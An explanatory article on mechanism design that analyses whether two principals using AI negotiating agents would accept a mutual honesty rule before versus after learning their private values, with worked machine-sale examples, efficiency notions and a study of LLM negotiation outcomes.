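# Support for a mutual honesty rule in negotiation before and after the parties know their own values

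## What does it mean to prefer an honesty rule before or after learning one's position?

An honesty rule in negotiation is an agreement, made before bargaining begins, that holds both sides' negotiators to some standard of truthfulness. The theory behind such rules belongs to mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies which rules lead to which outcomes when people know things about themselves that others cannot see. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) dates the field's turning point to 1972, when Leonid Hurwicz asked what incentive people have to share such information. The question now matters in practice because firms and individuals can send AI agents to bargain for them.

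Suppose a factory owner wants to sell a used milling machine to a workshop owner, and each has an AI agent to negotiate the price. On Monday, the platform hosting the talks offers both owners a contract that requires both agents to be honest. Neither owner knows yet what the machine is worth to them, because the seller doesn't know whether her other plant could use it and the buyer doesn't know whether a large order will come through. By Friday both have found out, and each has a reservation price, which is the lowest price the seller would take or the highest the buyer would pay. The platform then offers the same contract again. An owner who would have signed it on Monday can have good reason to refuse it on Friday.

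Each owner here is a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent negotiates. A principal's private value, also called their type, is what the deal is worth to them or costs them, and only they know it. Monday is the ex ante stage, before any principal knows their own private value. Friday is the interim stage, when each principal knows only their own. At the ex post stage, everyone knows all the values. A claim like "both sides want honesty" is incomplete unless it specifies the stage.

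### Three different rules

It is also incomplete until somebody says what the contract requires, because at least three different rules go by the name of honesty.

The mildest honesty rule bans only false statements, so it still allows a good deal of ordinary hard bargaining. The seller's agent cannot claim that the other plant needs the machine when the machine is headed for scrap. But the agent can decline to discuss the matter, and can open at a very high price, because a demand for $90,000 is neither true nor false.

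A duty to disclose goes further by obliging each agent to state its principal's reservation price. But if nobody can verify that price, the seller can give her agent a false one, and the agent will pass it on in good faith. Letting the other side read the agent's instructions would not fix this, because they would show only what the seller told her agent, which may not be what the machine is worth to her.

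Under verified disclosure, agents support their claims with evidence that rules out falsehood. The seller's agent produces a dealer's written offer, or the buyer's agent produces the signed order that makes the machine valuable. Verification alone does not stop either side from withholding an unfavorable document. A ban on false statements with perfect detection has much the same effect, since the parties can withhold a claim but cannot fake one. Only a duty to disclose combined with verification produces enforced honesty, under which each side's private value becomes reliably known to the other. A principal might readily accept a ban on lies but still object to a duty to disclose.

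### When telling the truth pays, and when signing does

In an example from Myerson's lecture, a seller has one object, worth either 0 or 80 to her and either 20 or 100 to the one buyer. Each value is equally likely, each party knows only their own, and both care only about expected profit. Here, the object is the milling machine and the values are in thousands of dollars. The seller at 0 and the buyer at 100 are high-gain types, while the seller at 80 and the buyer at 20 are low-gain types. Both parties can profit from a deal unless both are low-gain types.

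Under the equal-split rule, a mediator asks both sides for their values and sets the price halfway between them. Suppose the seller knows the machine is worth 0 to her, and the buyer is honest. If she tells the truth, she gets 10 if the buyer's value is 20 and 50 if it is 100, an average of 30. If she claims 80, she loses the sale if the buyer's value is 20 but gets 90 if it is 100, an average of 45, so she lies. An arrangement is incentive compatible when telling the truth is each informed party's best choice if the others do so, and the equal-split rule is therefore not incentive compatible.

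A mediator can fix this without a lie detector, but some sales are lost. When one side reports a high-gain type and the other a low-gain type, the mediator lets the sale go through only some of the time. A high-gain seller who pretends to be low-gain then risks losing the sale, and with the right odds that risk outweighs the better price. Myerson notes that the two sides have to report separately, because a high-gain seller who first heard that the buyer was high-gain would again pretend to be low-gain. Two AI agents that talk directly to each other don't automatically have that protection.

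Real bargainers often bluff, but the revelation principle justifies comparing only truthful plans. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, including those in which people lie, a mediator could collect honest reports, work out the lies each side would have told, and deliver the result those lies would have produced. Neither side would gain by deceiving this mediator, because a false report would only lead the mediator to use a lie that serves that side no better. So every outcome that bluffing can reach is also the outcome of some incentive-compatible plan.

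An honesty rule must give the parties reason to sign it as well as to tell the truth. A participation constraint requires that a party do at least as well by joining an arrangement as by refusing it, and whether it holds depends heavily on when the party decides. For example, a contract might oblige the two owners to trade at 50 whatever happens. On Monday the buyer expects the machine to be worth 60 on average, so he expects to gain 10 by signing. On Friday, if the big order has fallen through and the machine is worth 20 to him, signing costs him 30. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2024) treat the Friday version of the constraint as the binding one wherever the parties already know their types and either can walk away, so a rule that leaves some type worse off than no deal won't take effect.

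A principal who refuses to sign an honesty rule goes on to the status quo game, which is the ordinary bargaining, bluffing included, that takes place if no honesty rule is adopted. The rule therefore has to offer them at least what they expect to earn in that game, which is usually more than they would get from no deal.

### Six notions of efficiency

The standard way to keep all this straight comes from Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*. A rule is efficient, in the ordinary sense, if no rival rule would help somebody without hurting anybody. With private information that definition leaves two things open. One is the stage at which to measure help and hurt. The other is whether to count rivals that would only work if people told the truth against their own interest. Three stages and two answers to the question about rivals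 make six notions. "Classical" is the label for those that ignore incentives, "incentive" for those that respect them. In the machine example they look like this:

| Stage | Payoffs a rival must not lower | All rivals count | Only incentive-compatible rivals count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 2: an average for each principal | ex ante classical | ex ante incentive |
| Interim | 4: one for each type of each principal | interim classical | interim incentive |
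| Ex post | 8: one for each principal in each of the four pairings | ex post classical | ex post incentive |

At each later stage, a rival rule has more payoffs that it must not reduce, so an existing rule is harder to beat. Any rule that is efficient ex ante therefore stays efficient at the later stages. The converse can fail, and *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) explains why for the classical column. An ex ante efficient outcome is the best one for some weighting of the parties' welfare that is the same in every state of the world, while ex post efficiency lets the weighting change from state to state. This difference disappears in the machine example because the owners are risk-neutral and can transfer money one for one, so only equal weights work. A rule that transfers the machine exactly when the buyer values it more passes all three classical tests,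 but the stages give different results in the incentive column.

The bottom right cell is contested. Čopič (2017) recounts in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* that Holmstrom and Myerson discarded ex post incentive efficiency, arguing that no incentive problem remains once all information is public. Čopič objects that a rule nobody could have carried out is no real alternative to one that somebody could, however good it looks afterwards. That seems right for judging negotiations in hindsight. After a failed sale, saying the parties should have closed at 50 is much easier than naming a procedure that would have got them there.

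If verification makes a false report impossible, the incentive constraints drop out and classical efficiency is the right standard. If a rule forbids lies but those lies can't be detected, the incentive column applies, and some worthwhile deals will fail under even the best procedure. Holmstrom and Myerson show that informed parties may unanimously reject even an incentive-efficient rule, and they call a rule durable if informed parties would not reject it in this way.

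### Why gains for every type carry over to the average, and not back

A principal's ex ante payoff is the average of their interim payoffs, weighted by the chance of turning out to be each type. With two equally likely types:

ex ante payoff = ½ × (payoff if high-gain) + ½ × (payoff if low-gain)

A rule that raises both terms raises their average, whatever the weights. The reverse isn't true, because a rule can raise the average while lowering one of the terms.

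Four arrangements for selling the machine illustrate both parts of this claim. The first is a bluffing equilibrium of the equal-split rule, in which each high-gain party claims to be low-gain 60% of the time. The second and third are incentive-compatible plans from Myerson's lecture. In the half-trade plan, a high-gain party and a low-gain party trade half the time, at a price that gives the low-gain party the whole gain. In the five-sixths plan, they trade five times in six, at a price that gives the low-gain party none of the gain. The fourth is the equal-split rule with honesty enforced. The payoffs for the bluffing equilibrium and for enforced honesty follow by arithmetic from Myerson's figures, and each row applies to both buyer and seller.

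| Arrangement | High-gain type | Low-gain type | Ex ante average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split with bluffing | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Half-trade plan | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Five-sixths plan | 33.33 | 0 | 16.67 |
| Equal split, enforced honesty | 30 | 5 | 17.5 |

Both types do better under enforced honesty than under bluffing, so the average also rises, from 10 to 17.5. An owner facing that choice would agree to the rule both before and after learning their own value, whichever value it turned out to be.

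Switching from the half-trade plan to the five-sixths plan also raises the average, from 15 to 16.67. On Monday both owners favour the switch. On Friday a seller who has learned that the machine is worth 80 to her objects, because the switch would cut her expected profit from 5 to zero. Both plans are interim incentive efficient, meaning no other incentive-compatible plan is better for every type, but only the five-sixths plan is also ex ante efficient.

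Enforced honesty can also divide the types the other way. If it replaces the five-sixths plan, the average rises again, to 17.5, because no worthwhile sale fails any more, but this time the high-gain type drops from 33.33 to 30. So we can't tell from an ex ante case for a rule who will regret it, because that depends on what the rule replaces.

Support for the honesty rule also depends on what the parties expect to happen without it. The equal-split rule has another equilibrium in which the seller always claims 80 and the buyer, expecting this, is honest and pays 90 whenever he can afford it. In this equilibrium, the high-gain seller earns 45, compared with 30 under enforced honesty. The seller's ex ante average is 25, compared with 17.5, so she would also turn the contract down on Monday, before learning her type. Agreement is easier ex ante, mostly because nobody yet knows which type's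 interests to defend, but this does not help when a party expects to gain from bluffing whatever their type.

### Two meanings of "strong position"

People often say that parties in a strong position will resist honesty. The phrase is ambiguous, and the two readings point to opposite people.

On one reading, a strong party has a good alternative to the deal. *Getting to Yes*, the negotiation handbook that van Damme and Lang quote, ties bargaining power to how attractive each side finds "the option of not reaching an agreement". Myerson similarly uses "strong" for the low-gain type, the trader willing to trade at fewer prices (the seller at 80 or the buyer at 20).

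On the other reading, a strong party is one with a large gain to protect. The seller whose machine is headed for scrap is strong in this sense, although Myerson calls her weak. She is the high-gain type because she can make a great deal of money if the buyer never finds out that she would otherwise scrap the machine.

In the three equilibria that Myerson finds for the equal-split rule, the low-gain seller earns 5, 0 or 2. She earns 5 under enforced honesty, so she never loses by it. The high-gain seller earns 45, 10 or 18 in the same three equilibria and 30 under enforced honesty, so she stands to lose if she expected her bluff to work. The claim that strong parties resist honesty therefore fits the high-gain seller but not the low-gain seller, who has the good alternative.

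A good alternative may do little to improve a party's terms until the other side can check it. Van Damme and Lang study bargaining in which everyone knows that some agreement beats walking away, but the value of each side's alternative is private. If those values are statistically independent, any incentive-compatible procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement must give a party the same expected payoff whether their alternative is good or bad. Otherwise, everyone would claim a better alternative to win better terms, since doing so wouldn't risk the deal. The machine sale lies outside their model because the best outcome there is sometimes no sale. The same logic still helps to explain why a low-gain party might welcome verification, since without it the other side can't distinguish a true account of a good alternative from a bluff.

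## Why might both sides want enforced honesty before they know their values?

Before they learn their values, the two owners want enforced honesty mainly because bluffing destroys sales that would have left both of them better off. The strength of this reason depends on how much money the lost sales are worth. Two possible values on each side are too few to measure that well, so suppose instead that the machine could be worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to each owner, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. Below, v is the buyer's value and c is the seller's cost of giving up the machine, both in units of $100,000.

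### Why some good sales have to fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that bargaining skill cannot prevent every missed trade. Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one object. Both parties are risk-neutral, their values are independent, each value can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap. Under these conditions, any procedure that gives both sides a reason to be truthful, leaves neither side expecting a loss, whatever its value, and needs no outside money will sometimes fail to transfer the object even though the buyer values it more than the seller does. By the revelation principle, the result also applies to ordinary haggling in which the parties lie.

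A buyer with a value of $60,000 can always behave like a buyer with a value of $59,000. He would then get the machine as often as the $59,000 buyer and pay the same amount, but it would be worth $1,000 more to him each time. To keep him honest, the procedure has to leave him better off than the $59,000 buyer by at least $1,000 times the $59,000 buyer's chance of getting the machine. If every worthwhile sale goes through, that chance is 59%, because the buyer gets the machine whenever c is below v.

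Adding up such steps from zero shows that a buyer with value v must expect a gain of at least v²/2. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2. Each of these averages 1/6 over all possible values, so the buyer and seller together need an average of 1/3, but the sales produce only 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the smallest outside subsidy that would cover the shortfall is also 1/6, or about $16,667, so somebody would have to put in as much money as the trade is worth. Enforced honesty removes the need for a subsidy, because the $60,000 buyer can't pass for a $59,000 buyer and nobody has to pay him to tell the truth.

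Some sales fall outside the theorem's conditions. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest possible cost, both sides will always accept a fixed price in between, and honesty can only change how they divide the gains. A fixed price can also work when there are gaps between the possible values. In a counterexample from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Myerson makes a similar point about the earlier version of the machine sale. If the party whose value is 20 or 100 owned the machine, and the party whose value is 0 or 80 wanted to buy it, a take-it-or-leave-it price of 50 would always leave the machine with whoever valued it more.

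The impossibility also depends on the two values being independent. Zhang (2017), in *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*, notes that an efficient procedure can exist when the values are correlated, though it may require very large payments. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the parties can also trade efficiently, despite their secrets, if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth strongly affects what they would pay. Garratt and Pycia think that realistic degrees of risk aversion can be enough. That would make an honesty rule less useful to two families dealing over a house than to two large companies, which are probably closer to risk-neutral.

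### What the lost sales are worth

The usual model of bluffing in this setting comes from Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. The buyer and the seller each hand in a sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is above the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between, as under the equal-split rule. In the example with all values equally likely, the game has an equilibrium in which

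buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The buyer's formula comes from a trade-off. If he raises his bid by a dollar, he pays 50 cents more on every sale he would have made anyway, but he also makes a few extra sales, each worth v minus his bid. Since the seller's asks are spread evenly upward from 1/4, the buyer's chance of a sale is proportional to his bid minus 1/4. The two effects balance when v − bid = (bid − 1/4)/2, and solving for the bid gives the formula. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives the seller's formula.

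A buyer with a value of $70,000 bids $55,000, and a seller with a cost of $50,000 asks for about $58,333. They don't trade, so they lose a possible gain of $20,000. Trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25,000.

As a result, the owners trade 9/32 of the time (28%), compared with half the time under enforced honesty, so about 44% of the worthwhile sales fail. These are the sales with the least to gain, so the expected joint gain drops by only about 16%, from 1/6 ($16,667) to 9/64 ($14,063).

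With an equal split, enforced honesty therefore raises each owner's expected payoff by about 18.5%, from 9/128 to 1/12, or from $7,031 to $8,333. Both should sign on Monday if checking each other's claims costs each of them less than about $1,300.

A better-designed auction or a cleverer mediator could not get them the same money as long as values stay private and either side can walk away. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example, under any voluntary, self-financing procedure, the gap between v and c must average at least 1/2 across the sales that go through. Across all worthwhile sales the gap averages only 1/3. Giving up the sales with the smallest gaps raises this average and sacrifices the least total gain. If all sales with a gap below g are dropped, the rest average g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4. The sealed-offer equilibrium drops exactly these sales, so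 no such procedure can do better than its 9/64.

It is also the best result the sealed-offer game can produce. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, whose efficiency ranges from this maximum down to zero. In one simple case, both sides treat $50,000 as the only possible price and trade whenever it suits them both. Each expects to gain 1/16, or $6,250, and enforced honesty would raise that by a third. In the worst case, the buyer always bids nothing, the seller always asks for $100,000, and they never trade. So if two owners would otherwise share the gains evenly, enforced honesty would raise their expected gains by at least 18.5%.

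Some evidence suggests that people end up closer to the good outcomes than to the bad ones. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a set of eight experiments, found that subjects captured a large part of the available gains and bid roughly as in the equilibrium above. This suggests it would be a mistake to argue for an honesty rule by comparing it with total breakdown.

The exact percentages assume that all values are equally likely. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) bounds the loss from private information in a wider class of cases. If the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a well-chosen fixed price achieves at least half of the full-information gain, so enforced honesty could at most double what that price achieves.

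The figures also assume that both sides play an equilibrium. Crawford's *Efficient mechanisms for level-k bilateral trading* instead models people as thinking only a limited number of steps ahead about each other. The original account of the best procedures still broadly holds, but only if the designer can observe how many steps each trader thinks and uses procedures that make direct, truthful reports worthwhile.

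### Getting everything without a lie detector

Before they know their values, both sides have an alternative to enforced honesty. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with finding procedures that complete every worthwhile sale, balance their own budget and give both sides an incentive to tell the truth, without verifying what they say. The theorem doesn't rule out these procedures because they allow some buyers or sellers to expect a loss once they know their values.

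For the machine, one such contract works like this. Both owners report their values, and the machine goes to whoever reports the higher one. Whether or not it changes hands, the buyer pays the seller

payment = 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

where v and c are the reported values. If the buyer exaggerates his value slightly, he raises his chance of getting the machine, but the payment rises by just enough to cancel the benefit. Any larger exaggeration costs him money, and so does understating. Each owner expects 1/12, exactly as under enforced honesty with an equal split.

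This contract doesn't let either side leave. A buyer who learns on Friday that the machine is worth less than about $41,000 to him expects to lose money on it, and one who learns that the machine is worthless to him expects to lose $8,333. Under enforced honesty with an equal split, neither side ever trades at a loss. The choice on Monday therefore depends on whether it is easier to check what people claim or to hold them to a contract on which they now expect to lose money. For two firms with good lawyers and values that are hard to document, the no-exit contract might well be better.

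Trade can also be fully efficient without perfect verification. Zhang shows that a broker with imperfect information about the two values can sometimes achieve this, because the broker can respond differently to the same report from traders of different types. The buyer and seller can both gain from using a better-informed broker, even though that broker keeps more of the surplus.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis, an uninformed broker maximizes profit by allowing a sale only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2, twice the gap needed for a sale when both sides bluff. The two owners would then expect only about $2,083 each, much less than they would get from sealed offers. They therefore have reason to look carefully at who runs the platform, as well as at its rules.

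### When one side sets the price

So far, enforced honesty came with an equal split. Take that away and agreement can fail even before anybody knows anything.

Suppose everyone knows that the machine is worthless to the seller, so c is 0, and she can name a price that the buyer must take or leave. The buyer's value is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she charges p, she sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. At that price, she earns 1/4 on average, the buyer earns 1/8, and their joint gain is 3/8. Half the time there is no sale, even though a sale would always produce a joint gain.

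Under enforced honesty, she learns v and charges v, or a dollar less if she wants to be sure he accepts. Every sale goes through and the joint gain rises to 1/2, but the seller gets all of it and the buyer's gain drops from 1/8 to nothing. He should refuse the contract on Monday, because it can't make him better off, whatever his value turns out to be.

The seller can pay the buyer in advance to accept the rule. On average, the seller gains 1/4 ($25,000) from the rule and the buyer loses 1/8 ($12,500), so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. At $18,750, each ends up $6,250 ahead. A flat sum is enough on Monday because the buyer, before he knows his value, is giving up only the average. On Friday he knows his actual loss, which is $50,000 if his value is $100,000.

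Instead of a payment, the owners could write a division of the joint gain into the rule. The seller does better than her old 1/4 if she gets more than half of the gain, and the buyer does better than his old 1/8 if he gets more than a quarter. Giving the seller 60% would therefore make both better off. An equal split would double the buyer's payoff but leave the seller indifferent.

The same thing happens when both values are private and the buyer makes the only offer. Zhang points out that the buyer will never offer his full value, v, because he would then keep nothing. If the seller's possible costs are all equally likely, the buyer's best offer is v/2. The table compares what the owners expect under this and the other arrangements before they learn their values.

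| Arrangement | Buyer | Seller | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, with the bids given above | $7,031 | $7,031 | $14,063 |
| Fixed price of $50,000 | $6,250 | $6,250 | $12,500 |
| Buyer makes the only offer | $8,333 | $4,167 | $12,500 |
| Enforced honesty, equal split | $8,333 | $8,333 | $16,667 |
| Enforced honesty, buyer makes the only offer | $16,667 | $0 | $16,667 |

A buyer who already makes the only offer gains nothing from enforced honesty with an equal split. The seller gains a lot, so she would have to pay him to sign or accept less than half. If he keeps the right to name the price under the new rule, he would have to pay her instead.

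An advance payment can also persuade the seller who always claimed $80,000 in the earlier version of the sale. She loses $7,500 on average under enforced honesty with an equal split, but the buyer gains $12,500, so he can pay her more than $7,500 to agree and still gain.

If both sides are risk-neutral and have cash, then before they know their values, the right payment between them can make any rule that increases their joint gain acceptable to both. Neither side has private information at that stage, so asking for the payment reveals nothing. If they still fail to agree, something may be preventing the payment. One side may be short of cash, or the platform may offer its honesty contract as a standard form with no room for a price. The analysis also changes if the buyer can choose how much to disclose, since partial disclosure to a price-setting seller can leave him better off.

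### When disclosure comes too early

Risk-averse parties have a further worry. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical people who each own claims to next year's corn. Each will have 200 units in one state of the world and 80 in the other. A person who secretly learns which state is coming can profit by selling his claims to corn in the state that won't happen. But if everyone learns it together, prices adjust at once and everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway. In Hirshleifer's numbers, expected utility is 9.5370 with or without the public forecast.

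The forecast becomes useful once people can act on it. Hirshleifer adds a choice between small investments that pay off in different states, and public information lets everyone choose the right one. The machine sale resembles this second case, because owners who know v and c can tell whether the machine should be sold.

A public forecast can also do harm. In a variant of the example, two farmers face opposite risks. One gets 200 units in a dry year and 80 in a wet one, the other gets the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Before the forecast, they can agree to pool their harvests and have 140 each for certain. After it, the farmer who will have the good year has no reason to share. With the logarithmic utility that Hirshleifer uses, an even chance of 200 or 80 is worth the same as a certain 126.5. The forecast therefore leaves each farmer worse off by the equivalent of 13.5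 units, even though it is free and perfectly accurate. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

An honesty rule can have the same effect on the workshop owner, who fears losing his large order. While nobody knows what will happen to the order, he may find an insurer or persuade the seller to share the risk. Once bad news arrives and his agent has to disclose it immediately, he can no longer arrange either.

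The remedy is to settle the terms before the disclosure. If the owners agree on Monday to split any gain equally, the values they disclose on Friday will determine the price. The split also gives the buyer modest insurance, because each $10,000 fall in his value lowers the price by $5,000 if the sale still goes ahead. A contract that requires honesty on Friday but leaves the price open doesn't give him this protection.

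Hirshleifer's contrast between private and public information is also an argument for the rule. In his example, being the only one to learn the future raises a person's expected utility from 9.5370 to 10.2100, so people will pay for foreknowledge that does nothing for the group. Negotiators who hire investigators to guess each other's reservation price are often in the same position. If enforced honesty lets both sides save that money, the gain from signing is larger than 18.5%.

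### When the parties are competitors

Economists have studied this choice most thoroughly for competing firms that must decide, before learning about their costs or demand, whether to share that information. The joint gains come from changing how rivals respond, not from rescuing sales that would otherwise fail, so whether the firms favor sharing depends on what they are uncertain about.

Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, compared two firms that choose quantities with two firms that choose prices. When the unknown is demand common to both firms, price-setters do best to share their information and quantity-setters do best to conceal it. When the unknown is each firm's own costs, price-setters do best to conceal and quantity-setters do best to share. Price-setters who are uncertain about demand for their own product do best to reveal what they know, a result that Dai and Merotto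 (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, credit to Sakai (1986).

| What is uncertain | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand common to all firms | Conceal | Share |
| Each firm's own costs | Share | Conceal |
| Demand for each firm's own product | Share | Share |

A firm gains from openness if its rival's response helps it most when help is worth most. When a price-setting firm reveals that its costs are high, its rival expects it to charge more and raises its own price too. This sends customers to the high-cost firm, but that firm makes little on each one. When the firm's costs are low, each customer is worth a lot, but revealing those costs leads the rival to cut its price. On average, the firm loses by being open about its costs. It gains by being open about demand for its own product, because the rival then raises its price when the firm's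 margins are high.

Raith (1996) tried to bring virtually all such models under one set of principles. Currarini and Feri summarize the outcome in *Information sharing in oligopoly*: whether firms gain from disclosure depends on how precise and how correlated their signals are, rather than on whether they are uncertain about costs or demand. Disclosure is always profitable if each firm's uncertainty is independent of its rivals' or if each firm knows its own situation perfectly.

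That conclusion seems too broad. The profit formula in Currarini and Feri's summary has no term that multiplies a firm's own cost by its rivals' prices. Price competition requires that term, because when a rival raises its price, the firm gains customers, and those customers are worth less to it if its costs are high. The formula in Dai and Merotto includes the term. So the general result doesn't apply to firms that set prices and have private costs, and Gal-Or's argument for concealment still holds for them.

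Most of these results concern a firm that decides alone whether to open its books, and a mutual rule can attract firms that would never do so alone. Currarini and Feri give a condition for firms that choose quantities and face the same uncertain demand. Each firm does best to conceal whatever its rivals do. Yet a deal in which all firms share everything raises all their profits if

ε/δ < 2/(n + 1)

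where n is the number of firms and ε/δ measures how closely their products compete, with 1 meaning that the products are identical. For two firms the limit is 2/3, so two makers of fairly different products would both sign a mutual rule even though neither would disclose anything without one. With ten firms the limit falls to about 0.18, and a rule that covers the whole industry helps them only if their products barely compete.

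## Who turns against the rule once informed?

By Friday both owners know what the machine is worth to them, and those with the most to gain from a deal turn against enforced honesty with an equal split. When every value from $0 to $100,000 is equally likely, a buyer turns against the rule if his value is above about $85,400, and a seller if her cost is below about $14,600.

The alternative is the sealed-offer game, with both sides bluffing as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. The owners then trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and Myerson and Satterthwaite give the price as

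bluffing price = (v + c)/3 + 1/6

A buyer whose value v is above 1/4 trades with every seller whose cost is below x = v − 1/4. He gains 2x/3 from a seller with zero cost and x/3 from a seller with cost x, for an average of x/2 per trade. His chance of meeting a seller with a cost below x is x, so his expected gain is x²/2, or (v − 1/4)²/2. A buyer whose value is below 1/4 never trades, so his expected gain is zero.

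Under enforced honesty, a buyer with value v trades with every seller whose cost is below v. The chance of a sale is v, the joint gain from a sale averages v/2, and he keeps half of that gain, so he expects v²/4.

| Buyer's value | Sealed offers | Enforced honesty, equal split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $125 | $2,250 | +$2,125 |
| $50,000 | $3,125 | $6,250 | +$3,125 |
| $85,355 (v ≈ 0.854) | $18,214 | $18,214 | $0 |
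| $100,000 | $28,125 | $25,000 | −$3,125 |

Among buyers, those with a value of $50,000 gain the most from the rule and those with a value of $100,000 lose the most. Sellers' payoffs mirror buyers', so a seller with a cost of $20,000 has the same payoffs as a buyer with a value of $80,000.

Each side has about a 14.6% chance of ending up against the rule, so at least one side objects in about 27% of pairings, although both owners would have signed on Monday. These pairings account for about 65% of the money to be made from trade, because at least one owner in each has a lot to gain. They account for only about 35% of the money lost to bluffing, since high-gain owners usually manage to trade anyway. These figures assume that an owner who refuses the contract goes back to the same sealed-offer game, and that the other side learns nothing from the refusal.

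### Why the high-gain types lose

Bluffing and the equal split give the same price, $50,000, when the buyer's value and the seller's cost add up to $100,000. Each dollar above that total raises the equal-split price by 50 cents but the bluffing price by only 33 cents. When the buyer's value is very high, the total is nearly always above $100,000, so he pays more under the honesty rule. If he values the machine at $100,000 and the seller's cost is $40,000, he pays $63,333 after bluffing and $70,000 under the rule.

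Across all the sellers he might meet, these higher prices cost the $100,000 buyer $4,688 on average. In return, he can now buy from sellers with costs between $75,000 and $100,000, whom he would have missed by bluffing. But he gains little from each of these extra sales, so they are worth only $1,563 to him.

He gains from bluffing because the seller can't tell him apart from buyers who value the machine less. He bids $75,000, as an honest buyer who valued it at $75,000 would. If his value rose by $1,000, he could keep the same bid and gain the full $1,000 whenever they traded, but under enforced honesty the seller would get half of the increase.

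A low-gain buyer has the opposite problem. The $30,000 buyer bids $28,333, which is close to the truth, but the seller can't know that. If her cost is $10,000, she asks for $31,667, hoping to meet a buyer with a higher value, and they lose a joint gain of $20,000. If he could prove that he can't go above $30,000, they would trade at $20,000. He also has no reason to pose as somebody with more to gain. Myerson points out that a low-gain seller who did this would only get an offer to sell at a loss.

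### Do strong parties prefer concealment?

The claim is wrong in this example if a strong party is one with a good alternative. A good alternative lowers the most a buyer will pay. Suppose the machine would bring the workshop $100,000, but another dealer offers an identical one for $50,000. The buyer should now pay at most $50,000, so he goes from losing $3,125 under the rule to gaining $3,125, and he would gladly show the seller the dealer's written offer.

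If a strong party is one with a large gain to protect, the claim is right only about the extreme cases. A buyer with a value of $80,000 has a large gain to protect and still does slightly better under enforced honesty.

Van Damme and Lang's model gives a cleaner test, because each side's only secret is how good its alternative is. Suppose two firms can earn $100,000 together, and each has another offer worth either $10,000 or $40,000, with equal odds. If neither firm's offer can be verified, any procedure that always ends in agreement and treats the firms alike must give each an expected share of $50,000, whichever offer it holds. Van Damme and Lang prove that this holds even when the alternatives are correlated, as long as the parties can pay each other and every combination of alternatives is possible. So a firm with the better offer can't use it to get better terms, even if the other firm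 usually has the worse offer in that case.

If both firms instead prove their other offers and split equally whatever they earn above them, the firm with the $40,000 offer expects $57,500 and the firm with the $10,000 offer expects $42,500. The firm with the better offer therefore wants honesty, and the other wants concealment. Honesty creates no extra money here because the firms would have agreed anyway, and on Monday a risk-neutral firm would have had no reason to favor or oppose the rule.

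In the theory, a party prefers concealment when the truth about it would worsen its terms by more than the extra deals are worth. "Strong parties prefer concealment" is therefore a bad summary, at least for deals like these, although in some cartels and lawsuits a party with a good alternative does object to the rule.

### The number of objectors depends on how well bluffing works

The 27% figure applies to one way of bargaining without the rule, and nobody objects under two alternatives from the earlier comparison. If the owners would otherwise trade at a fixed price of $50,000, a buyer with a value v above that expects (v − 1/2)/2, which is less than the v²/4 he expects under the rule unless v is 1, when the two are equal. If the buyer would otherwise make the only offer, he expects v²/4 with or without the rule, and no seller does worse under the rule.

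Both of these arrangements achieve 75% of the possible joint gain, while sealed offers achieve 84%. Myerson's version of the sale, with two possible values on each side, fits this pattern. The high-gain seller preferred enforced honesty to the equilibrium in which both sides bluffed, which achieved only 57% of the joint gain. She did not prefer it to the equilibrium in which only she bluffed, which achieved 86%. The pattern doesn't always hold, because the division of the gains matters too. But when the parties already complete most of the valuable sales while bluffing, high-gain types get little from a rule to make up for a worse price.

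The sealed-offer equilibrium is probably an unusually hard test for the rule. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies sealed offers in which the price can be set at any fixed point between the bid and the ask. It proves that the equilibria fall short of the best available procedure for nearly all beliefs the traders might have about each other, with equally likely values as an exception. The equilibrium is still a sensible baseline, because the experimental subjects in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* bid roughly this way.

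AI agents may be an even harder test. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. In the main self-play trials, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, before subtracting losses from delay. If little is lost without a rule, enforced honesty mostly moves money from one side to the other, and more of the high-gain principals should object. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and under Liang and Xu's assumptions about delay, this used up 21% to 34% of the possible gain. A rule that let agents settle immediately could be worth a lot to principals in a hurry.

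The choice of model also matters. When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A buyer who expects 70% has an obvious reason to refuse an equal split even before he learns his value.

### The objection is to the price

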